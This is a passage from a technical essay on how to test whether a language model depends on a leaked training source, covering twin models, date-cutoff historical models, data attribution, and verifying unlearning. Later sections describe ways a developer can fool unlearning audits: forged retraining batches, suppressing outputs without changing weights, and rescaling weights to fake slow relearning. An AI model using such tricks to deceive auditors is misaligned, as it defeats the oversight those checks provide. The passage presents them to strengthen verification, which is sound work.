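That second model is a *twin* of the first. For a fair comparison, the company has to redo everything the manual influenced and keep everything else.

The twin therefore gets the same architecture, settings and number of training steps. It also gets the same documents in the same order, with other text in place of the manual. But if a model trained on the manual wrote some of the practice questions, the company has to replace those too. It may even have to rebuild the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, because developers build tokenizers by counting which strings are common in their data. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built partly from later text can give compact tokens to terms that were still rare at the date under study. One manual would hardly change a tokenizer, but a rival's outputs might if they made up a tenth of the data.

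Some researchers save money by starting both twins from the same finished weights and leaving the source out of the later training only. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) did this in *GUDA* with artistic styles and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Such twins show what a style contributed during the later training, but not whether the starting weights already contained it.

### How many runs it takes

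Two models trained on identical data will get slightly different scores if they start from different random weights, so a gap between the model and its twin may not be caused by the manual. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates two questions. The first is how this particular model would have turned out without some of its data, which the company can answer by fixing all the random choices and changing only the data. The second is how models trained this way turn out on average, which takes many runs with different random choices.

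With the random choices fixed, one twin is enough to answer the first question. But the answer can be hard to interpret, because in some training setups a tiny change to the data shifts the results erratically. The company could check for this by training a few more twins, each without some other 400-page document instead of the manual. If their scores differ from the original's as much as the first twin's score does, the contents of the manual probably didn't cause the first twin's difference.

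Answering the second question can take many training runs. Suppose scores on the 200 questions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the company has promised that the manual makes a difference of less than two points. With one model of each kind, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 2.1 points ($1.5 \times \sqrt{2}$), which is more than the two-point margin. If the manual makes no difference, the company needs about eight models of each kind to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point benefit with 95% confidence. If it trained only two of each and reported "no significant difference," that result would show very little.

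### Whether small twins are enough

Nobody will train a frontier model sixteen times to resolve a dispute over one manual, so most tests will compare small models trained with and without it. Their results can wrongly suggest that a frontier model would have the capability without the manual, or that it wouldn't.

A small model may retain nothing from one pass over the manual. The small twins, one trained on the manual and one not, will then score the same even if a larger model would have learned from it. The company should first check that the twin trained on the manual can answer questions whose answers appear only in the manual. If it can't, the comparison can't show whether the manual would matter to a larger model. A small model may also need the manual for something that a large one could work out from general chemistry, in which case the comparison overstates how much the large model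 depends on the manual.

Pairs of several sizes are better evidence because they show whether the gap shrinks or grows as the models get larger. If it grows, that would be a reason not to rely on the smallest pair, even if that pair showed no difference. Extrapolating to a model a hundred times larger still involves some guesswork.

### Models that stop at a date

Training a twin also requires finding everything that derives from the source, including summaries, translations and forum posts. A cutoff date earlier than the source avoids this search, provided no later text gets into the training data. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have learned from Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, or from anybody's account of it.

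Researchers have built quite a few such models, often to study history or to test forecasts without training the model on the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models of this kind, lists several families. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion weights, comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

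If the manual leaked in 2019, the chemistry company could compare the 2018 and 2020 models from a yearly series on the catalyst questions. Other material published in between could also explain an improvement, so the company should also compare the models on questions about solvents, which the manual doesn't cover. An improvement on catalysts alone would point to the manual or to other new work on catalysts.

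In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger historical model, talkie, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend it doesn't know the source is no substitute for training a model without it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, prompted leading models to write as if they lived in an earlier period, and the results were unconvincing. Fine-tuning on old texts helped, but human readers could still tell the output from real historical prose. The researchers consider training from scratch the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Their small model, GPT-1914, would have cost about $1,440 to train on commercial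 computers.

### How later text gets in

Even training from scratch keeps out later text only if the documents are dated correctly, and the researchers who build these models have found many ways for later text to get in. Old books contain modern introductions and footnotes, libraries add stamps and catalog numbers, and scanning projects add web addresses. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into old texts.

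Talkie's developers filtered its training data with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the classifier missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Teaching the model to hold a conversation creates another route for modern influence. The talkie team first trained it on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference books. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers, and finished by training it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback gives talkie some modern habits; the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles afterward.

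Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff. They built its tokenizer from the historical text. In its conversational training, every answer could use only words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this." A modern model wrote the first 1,000 questions, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM then wrote the questions for about 288,000 answers.

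They then tested several historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers that also gave the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, self-instructed version | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
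| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

The low figures in the last column have to be read together with those in the column before it. Mr. Chatterbox recalls almost nothing from its own period, so its failure to recall later events is weak evidence that none leaked in. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, the higher figures would suggest that about 3% of later events had leaked (0.6 divided by 20.3). The true share could be larger, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and so are harder to recall.

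Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way their largest collection dates its items. It gives each item a single year, which for a journal can be the year of its first issue, so later volumes of journals that began before 1913 could get into the training data. Similarly, a company that excludes a source by date could admit it through a web page created before the source leaked and updated afterwards.

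A model's name can be a slightly inaccurate description of its training data. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developer's page for one version of GPT-1900, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and the developer trained a strictly pre-1900 version separately.

### What the date-limited models could work out

Levine and colleagues tested a series of historical models on programming in Python, a language created decades after their cutoff. The prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than their modern twins, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places,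 and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that decodes the message.

That is a modest achievement, but it is good evidence for a narrow claim. No Python program existed in 1930, so unless a modern document slipped through the filter, the model completed the task without training on any Python code. The examples in the prompt showed it what the language looks like.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a much harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. A model given all knowledge from before 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis and describes a version of the test in which the model also receives the relevant observations and some consistency constraints.

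Such help makes a success harder to interpret. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, another page by GPT-1900's developer, describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict 19th-century physics. That version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test. But whoever chose the observations knew which ones had turned out to matter, and Luo and colleagues report that modern language models wrote the answers used to teach GPT-1900 to follow instructions. The score is therefore weak evidence that a model could have found the new physics from 19th-century texts alone.

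Failures are even harder to interpret, because the historical models differ from modern ones in much more than what they could have read. A model may fail to rediscover an idea because its training text was poorly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gives only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%.

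The wording and choice of test questions also affect how models compare. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a model trained on the web, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 1.2. When talkie's developers removed questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930, the gap between talkie and its modern twin shrank by about half.

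A date-limited model can therefore provide stronger evidence that a capability doesn't need a source than that it does. If a model from before the leak answered the catalyst questions well, the chemistry company would have a strong argument that the capability didn't depend on the leaked material. If the model answered badly, the company would still have to rule out the other differences between the models as the cause.

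### The influence of one example

Training a twin is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a twin's behavior without training one. *Data attribution* methods try to do this by estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. The classic method is the *influence function*.

Suppose the company trained on $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and training found the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as low as possible:

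$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$ when the weights are $\theta$. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $\nabla L(\hat\theta) = 0$. If the company deletes one example $z$, its share drops out of the sum and the lowest point moves by some amount $\Delta$. At the new lowest point,

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta + \Delta) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

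When $n$ is large, one example matters little and $\Delta$ is small. The first term is then approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of all second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat\theta$. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upward in each direction. In the second term, replacing $\hat\theta + \Delta$ with $\hat\theta$ causes only a tiny error. Solving for the shift gives

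$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

A capability $f$ then changes by about its own gradient times this shift:

$$f(\hat\theta + \Delta) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta) \cdot H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ kept the weights from moving in that direction, so removing $z$ shifts them that way. $H^{-1}$ makes the shift large where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ picks out the part of the shift that affects the capability. The measure of the capability, $f$, has to vary smoothly with the weights, so the company would use the average log probability the model gives to the correct answers instead of the share of questions it gets right.

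A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model predicts only a drying temperature, the data are 118, 119, 120, 121 and 142 degrees, and the loss is half the squared error. The best weight is the mean, 124, and $H$ is 1. For the reading of 142, the gradient of the loss is $124 - 142 = -18$, so the formula predicts that deleting that reading moves the mean by $-18/5 = -3.6$, to 120.4. The true mean of the other four is 119.5. The estimate is off because one reading out of five is a large share of the data. With 1,000 readings, the predicted shift would be within about 0.1% of the true one.

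The assumptions behind this formula don't hold for language models. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a lowest point, and there may be many such points. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full: for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, it would have about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ entries. Most attribution methods therefore use a rough approximation.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the Hessian by giving every example an importance of 1, where 0 means absent. After training, their method goes back through every training step to calculate the exact rate at which $f$ would change if each example's importance changed slightly. To predict the effect of deleting a group of examples, it adds up their rates and reverses the sign. This assumes that $f$ changes linearly with importance, so the prediction is exact for tiny changes but approximate for full deletion.

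This calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If the firm asks about one manual and one capability, training the twin takes less. Attribution is worthwhile when there are many suspected sources, because a single calculation covers every example in the data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one calculation can also cover many questions if only their average matters. An average over all 200 catalyst questions therefore takes no more compute than one question, while separate results for each would take 200 times as much.

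### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually test an attribution method against retraining. They pick many random subsets of the data, perhaps 1% each, and train a new model without each one. They then compare the ranking of the predicted effects with the ranking of the real effects. A rank correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Ilyas and Engstrom's method scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20% of it, because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate.

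Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to get separate results for many questions. They made fewer backward calculations, each covering a well-chosen mixture of questions, and estimated the rest. The table gives scores for their best method at each budget, tested against 300 models, each retrained without a random 1% of the data.

| Backward calculations for 500 questions | Image classifier | Small language model |
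|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The exact method is impressive, but the versions that need less compute are still too weak to support a claim of no dependence. The language-model results cover only fine-tuning. The small model in the table has 92 million weights and was fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. Nobody in these experiments applied attribution to a large model's whole training, which is where a leaked manual would most likely be.

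A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. A method that made every effect ten times too small would still score 1, and the company could then report that the manual accounted for 0.3 points when it accounted for three. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were also close in absolute terms, but the older methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

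Using random subsets hides another weakness. If a dataset contains two copies of the manual, removing a random 1% of the data removes both only about once in 10,000 draws, so the usual accuracy measure would almost never test the effect of removing both.

### When two copies hide each other

Suppose the model can learn the drying method from either copy, so that it needs only one of them. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be 0 if the company keeps a copy and 1 if it deletes it, and let $f$ be 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if it doesn't. Then

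$$f = 1 - d_1 d_2$$

Deleting the first copy alone gives $f = 1 - 1 \times 0 = 1$, so nothing changes, and the same is true of the second copy. Each copy therefore has an influence of zero, and the two influences add up to zero. But deleting both copies gives $f = 1 - 1 \times 1 = 0$, and the capability is gone.

The straight-line method fails in the same way. At the starting point, where the company keeps both copies, the slope of $f$ with respect to $d_1$ is $-d_2 = 0$, and the slope with respect to $d_2$ is also zero. Even with perfectly calculated slopes, the method would predict that deleting both copies changes nothing.

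Zero is the wrong answer if the second copy is a repost of the manual, because the counterfactual model would have neither copy and the capability depends entirely on the manual. If the second copy is instead an independently written textbook, the counterfactual model keeps it, and zero is correct. The company could then truthfully tell the firm that the model doesn't depend on the manual, and tell the textbook's publisher the same about the textbook, although the model learned from both.

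### Removing a whole group

The obvious remedy for hidden copies is to delete all of them together. Murata and colleagues at Sony do this for image generators. They point out that adding up scores for individual images fails because the images in a group interact. Ideally, the model would be retrained once for each group, such as an artist's style, with that group left out, but this takes too much computation when there are many groups.

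Their method, GUDA, replaces retraining with *unlearning*, which changes the finished model so that it behaves as if a group had been absent:

1. They make a copy of the finished model for each group. They train the copy to stop using what it learned from that group, while keeping its behavior on all the other images close to the original's.
2. Given a generated image, they calculate how well the original model explains it, using a standard lower bound on the image's log probability.
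3. They calculate the same figure for each altered copy. If the figure drops a lot when one style is gone, that style contributed a lot to the image.

On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining. GUDA also identified the most influential groups more reliably than methods that look for similar training images or score images one at a time. The altered copies can be reused, so each new image requires only the last two steps.

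A company that wants to claim no dependence has to show that the effect is small, which a correct ranking alone does not establish. An altered copy that had only partly unlearned the manual would make the effect look smaller than it is. Murata and colleagues say they use unlearning as an approximation, not as certified deletion. Some researchers instead design models so that a source can be removed exactly.

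GUDA also requires each training example to belong to exactly one group. If one group is an artist's paintings and another contains close imitations, the model may keep the style when either group is removed. Similarly, if the company had filed the two copies of the manual in different groups, the model might keep the capability when either copy was removed.

### Gunn's data-deletion scheme

Gunn analyzes hidden copies mathematically. In the formula $f = 1 - d_1 d_2$, the slopes at $d_1 = d_2 = 0$ are zero, but the coefficient of $d_1 d_2$ is not. A method that also measured how pairs of deletions interact would therefore give the right answer for two copies. Three copies would require measuring interactions among triples, and more copies would require still larger groups. There are far too many combinations to store, since a trillion examples already form about $5 \times 10^{23}$ pairs.

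His scheme never lists the combinations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer assigns every example a random number. Together these numbers form a random *direction* in which to vary how much of each example to remove.
2. The developer trains the model while keeping track of how every weight would respond to a small move in that direction. This includes the slope, the curvature and a few higher-order terms.
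3. The developer repeats this for many random directions and stores the results.
4. Later, someone names a set of examples to delete and a capability to measure. The scheme calculates the capability from the stored results, gives each direction a weight according to its overlap with the deleted set, and combines the estimates. The random errors tend to cancel out.

The developer doesn't need to know the suspected source or the capability in advance. The firm could ask about the manual years after training, and a publisher could use the same stored results to ask about a novel. In Ilyas and Engstrom's method, by contrast, the developer has to choose the capability before running the calculation that takes a lot of computing power.

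Gunn proves that the scheme works if training is *stable*. Roughly, this means that the combined size of the $r$-way interactions has to shrink faster than exponentially as $r$ grows. For a fixed number of deleted examples, the prediction error is then at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$. The developer chooses both numbers. Training, prediction and storage all become more expensive by a factor of about

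$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from smaller factors. Halving the error therefore quadruples the cost.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation even in simple cases. For the two copies of the manual, the bound in Gunn's theorem is about $23\varepsilon$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.004, which makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ more than 50,000. This is a worst-case bound, and the scheme may do much better in practice, but a developer who expects only one dispute would do better to train a twin.

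The experiments are tiny, as Gunn says. He trained microgpt, a minimal language model that learns from a list of names, for 1,000 steps with one name at a time, using a slightly changed version of its standard training recipe. The interactions shrank about as fast as the theory requires. He then predicted how well the model would handle the name "max" if the 18 names containing an "x" had been missing from its training. With 500 random directions, the predictions that included curvature and higher terms were more accurate than the straight-line prediction, as the example of the two copies suggests.

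Nobody knows yet whether large models are stable in this sense. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with the number of weights or examples, and a source with hundreds of paraphrases would involve many more than 18 deletions. So far, the scheme mainly shows that good predictions about related documents may be possible without retraining.

### Sources that nobody listed

All these attribution methods divide responsibility among the examples that the developer lists. Someone using Gunn's scheme must first search the training data for the source and mark what to delete. If the developer trained on the manual but left it off the list, there is nothing to mark, and the manual gets no score.

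A method that uses only the finished weights and the listed data would probably attribute the drying method to the listed documents most like the manual, such as the licensed textbook. The company could then, in good faith, present a detailed analysis that traces the capability to a source it had every right to use.

A comparison with a twin can also mislead if the twin's training data still contains a copy of the source. Suppose the company deletes the copies of the manual it knows about and trains a twin on the rest, which includes a translation that nobody found. The twin answers the catalyst questions just as well as the original, so the company concludes that the original never needed the manual, even though both models learned the method from it.

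Replaying the training exactly gives some protection, because a replay without the hidden text should produce different weights from those the company released. A verifier would have to check that the weights match, as with any other training record. The firm could also ask an independent team to collect its own chemistry data and train a model of similar size on it. If that model also recommended the unusual drying method, the firm would have to look for a leak in the new data too, or accept that a model can work out the method without the manual.

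## Is unlearning as good as never having learned?

Suppose the chemistry company finds the manual in its training data after all. Training a new model would be expensive, so the company would rather make its existing model unlearn the manual. Some kinds of unlearning produce almost the same model as that of a rival that never had the manual, while others only keep the manual's contents out of the model's answers.

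### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is *exact* if the result matches what training without the source would have produced. The simplest exact method is to delete the source and retrain from scratch. *Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing weights to get close to that result with much less computation. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that an approximate method can be certified if there is a proven limit on how far its results differ from those of retraining.

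The usual limit uses two numbers, ε and δ, which are unrelated to those in Gunn's scheme. Because training involves random choices, retraining could produce many different models, some more likely than others. An (ε, δ) guarantee means that, for every possible set of models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the chance that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

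If δ is negligible, this limits what anyone can find out by inspecting the model. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have come from unlearning or from clean retraining. With ε = 0.1, no test can make her more than 52.5% sure that it came from unlearning. With ε = 3, a test could make her 95% sure, so a certificate with a large ε guarantees very little.

The common unlearning methods for language models have no such guarantee. *K-Bench* (2026) divides them into two families. Weight-based methods train the model further, for example to raise its loss on the manual while keeping its loss on other text low. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's input, internal activity or output while it runs, so whatever the weights contain about the manual stays there.

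### A model that stays silent

Developers often judge unlearning by asking a model questions about the source. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested whether this works, using models whose true state was known. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then made them unlearn 48 of the cities, and also trained versions that never learned those 48 for comparison.

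In some of the unlearned versions, Kaleem froze the lower layers, the early stages of the model's processing, so whatever those layers had encoded about the cities was still there. Yet these versions gave the right city about as rarely as the versions that never learned it. Attempts to tell the two groups apart by their answers scored only 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Ordinary further training can have a similar effect. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then trained them further on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

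A model's failure to give facts from a source can even be evidence that it did learn the source. A model that never learned where someone was born should give the true city neither an unusually high nor an unusually low probability. But all of Kaleem's unlearned models gave the true city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did, typically by a factor of more than 2,000 even in the mildest case. General damage to the models explains only part of this drop. If the chemistry model gives the firm's drying temperature a much lower probability than the temperatures on either side, someone probably trained it to avoid that answer.

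### Comparison with a retrained model

A better test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the source. A company that could afford to retrain its real model could release the retrained one instead, so researchers make the comparison on small models to find out which unlearning methods work.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran 45 experiments on five families of models. They taught each model invented facts, tried to remove some of them, and compared the results with a model trained without those facts. Many unlearned models looked adequate when the test used the same wording as the training. On rephrased questions, they still assigned the supposedly forgotten facts a probability about 17 times that expected from a model that never learned them. This seems to be the opposite of the effect with the avoided cities, since these models retained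 too much of the removed information, although Kaleem cites it as the same effect.

Since retrained models differ from one another, Yang and Yeung measured how much theirs varied and treated differences smaller than that as noise. They also tried fixed pass marks that need no retrained model for comparison. The retrained model, which had never seen the facts, met all of these marks in only one of 45 experiments, so a company could fail such a test even if its model had never learned from the restricted source.

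### Planted examples and proofs of retraining

A data owner who can't train models can plant something in her data before she hands it over. In the schemes that Zhang and colleagues describe, she includes examples with deliberately wrong labels, later asks the provider to delete them, and checks whether the model still gives the wrong labels. The firm could put a harmless false detail on one page of its manual. If the model still repeated the detail after the supposed unlearning, the firm would know it had failed. If the model no longer repeated the detail, the AI company might have suppressed only that detail and left the rest of what the model learned from the manual.

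Alternatively, the provider can hand over a record of the retraining for a verifier to repeat. The same paper shows that a dishonest provider can pass both checks. The provider retrains without the deleted examples but picks batches that move the weights much as those examples did. Replaying the steps exposes most forged training histories, but not this one, because every step in the record is real.

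The trick depends on the provider being free to choose the batches. If a hash of the dataset determined their order, as Choi and colleagues proposed for training records, the provider would lose most of that freedom. Like other forgeries, the trick also needs similar data to replace the deleted examples.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, distinguishes deceptions that exploit a model's weights from those that target its behavior. Yang and Yeung tried a crude behavioral deception, lowering the model's scores for the answers it was supposed to forget by a fixed amount. This removed nothing from the weights, yet the model passed all their output tests in 12 of the 45 experiments.

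### Recovering facts by further training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more reliable test. They made a model with 8 billion weights unlearn facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining the model on 628 of them shouldn't help it answer questions about the other 157. But for facts from the model's original training, accuracy on those 157 returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, at settings that did little damage to the model's other abilities.

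A model that had never learned any of the facts was also retrained, using randomly generated birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the held-back questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The retraining therefore wasn't simply teaching the model the answers.

When Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods worked much better, and retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove. Since Kaleem and Yang and Yeung also worked with facts added to already trained models, their results may also make unlearning look more effective than it is.

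Kaleem combined a similar test with *probes*, simple classifiers used to read a fact from a model's internal activity. After two common unlearning methods, the probes found no more trace of the cities than in a model that was never taught them. The retraining test still distinguished the model produced by one method from the never-taught model, with a score of 0.82. For the other method, the scores on the larger model were only 0.58 to 0.61. With 48 people, any one of these scores could be due to chance, though all three runs differed in the same direction.

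The firm could train a copy of the chemistry model on 300 pages of the manual and ask it about arbitrary details on the other 100, such as batch numbers. If the copy answered correctly, the original model's weights must have contained those details. If it didn't, the result would be less conclusive because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model might pass their test without removing anything.

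Forgotten text can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which a model recovered forgotten keywords after a few updates on harmless sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones. Text on the same topic did not bring the keywords back. A customer who fine-tunes the company's model on ordinary documents might restore the drying method without knowing it.

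### Leaving the source out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* compares later safeguards with never training on the material. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dual-use biology. They repeated some of the remaining documents so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

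*Deep Ignorance* compared models trained on filtered data with an unfiltered model protected by *circuit breaking*, a later round of training that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. At first, both methods suppressed hazardous knowledge about equally well. When the models were trained further on biology papers, the filtered ones resisted learning that knowledge for more than ten times as long.

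Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This result is more revealing because those articles didn't teach the missing biology, so the knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defense worked when the researchers both trained the models further and included the abstracts in the prompt.

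The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends on how the data is filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared models with 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to learn medicine as an unlearned model needed to relearn it. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

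### What the speed of relearning reveals

It is tempting to treat slow relearning as evidence that a model never saw a source. But two models can give identical answers and learn at very different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two weights, so its output is $y = uv$. One training step of size $\eta$ that pushes the output up changes it by about

$$\eta\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

With $u = v = 1$, the output is 1 and the change is $2\eta$. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the output is still 1, but the change is about $100\eta$, so the second model initially learns 50 times as fast.

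Language models contain pairs of weight tables in which anyone with the weights can multiply one table by a number and divide the other by it without changing any answer. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then trained them on biology questions.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions after 293 updates | Accuracy on new questions |
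|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Their conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance to further training goes too far. The rescaled filtered model still did somewhat worse on new questions than the unfiltered one, and they tested 293 updates, while the original study ran 10,000. But their last row weakens the case for using relearning speed as proof, because a developer that trained on a source could, with almost no effort, make its model relearn the material as slowly as one that never saw it.

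In other experiments too, how quickly a model learned material did not reliably reflect whether it had been exposed to it before. *DETER* (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, and the resulting models were harder to teach medicine than models for which it had only been filtered out. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators regained less of the forgotten material than retrained ones on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity photographs.

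Fast relearning is ambiguous too, because a model that knows a lot of chemistry will learn a chemistry manual quickly even if it has never seen it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned after one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but not after training on related text that left it out. The fast return means little unless one knows how quickly a model that never held the secret would learn it.

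A verifier should compare how quickly the model relearns the material with how quickly a similar model that never saw the source learns it, and should try several training methods. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for instance, proposes a way to slow relearning that worked less well against Adam, a very common training algorithm. Even then, relearning speed is weaker evidence than the model recovering details that were not in the new training data.

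### Models built for removal

Exact removal is much easier if the developer prepares for it before training. SISA, an early method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, splits the data into separate *shards*, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the original computation. But if 60 copies of the manual were scattered at random, about 19 of the 20 models would need retraining. The models also can't learn from one another's data.

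*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a single model in which each source has its own small set of artificial neurons, drawn from a common pool, alongside neurons that all sources share. Facts that appear in only one source tend to collect in that source's neurons, and the developer removes the source by switching them off. In a model trained on six million Wikipedia articles, this came close to retraining without the chosen article. The method also withstood further training on the Harry Potter books, which reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. However, it only approximates retraining, and a fact that appeared in several leaked copies of the manual would probably end up in the shared neurons.

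A developer with a complete log can instead repeat the training run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for every step. To delete an example, the system goes back to a checkpoint from before the example was first used and reruns training from there, with that example's weight in the loss set to zero and everything else in its original place.

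On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay matched, bit for bit, a separate run without the deleted examples. When Abdullah X moved later examples forward to close the gaps left by the deleted ones, a smaller model ended up with different weights. Leaving the gaps and closing them both use the same remaining data, so a company that promises the model it "would have had" without the manual should specify which method it means.

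The replay can take almost as long as the original run. If $m$ deleted examples are scattered at random, the expected share of the training to repeat is roughly

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Removing one example means repeating half of the training run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. The manual's 250,000 tokens might fill about 120 examples, which would mean repeating 99%. The experiments covered only further training of existing models, so the replay doesn't remove anything the starting weights already contained.

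A method from Sony needs no retraining at all. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, build an image generator from a fixed base model and one small add-on per source. When a user enters a prompt $c$, the system combines them:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{g \in G} w_g(c)\, \Delta\theta_g$$

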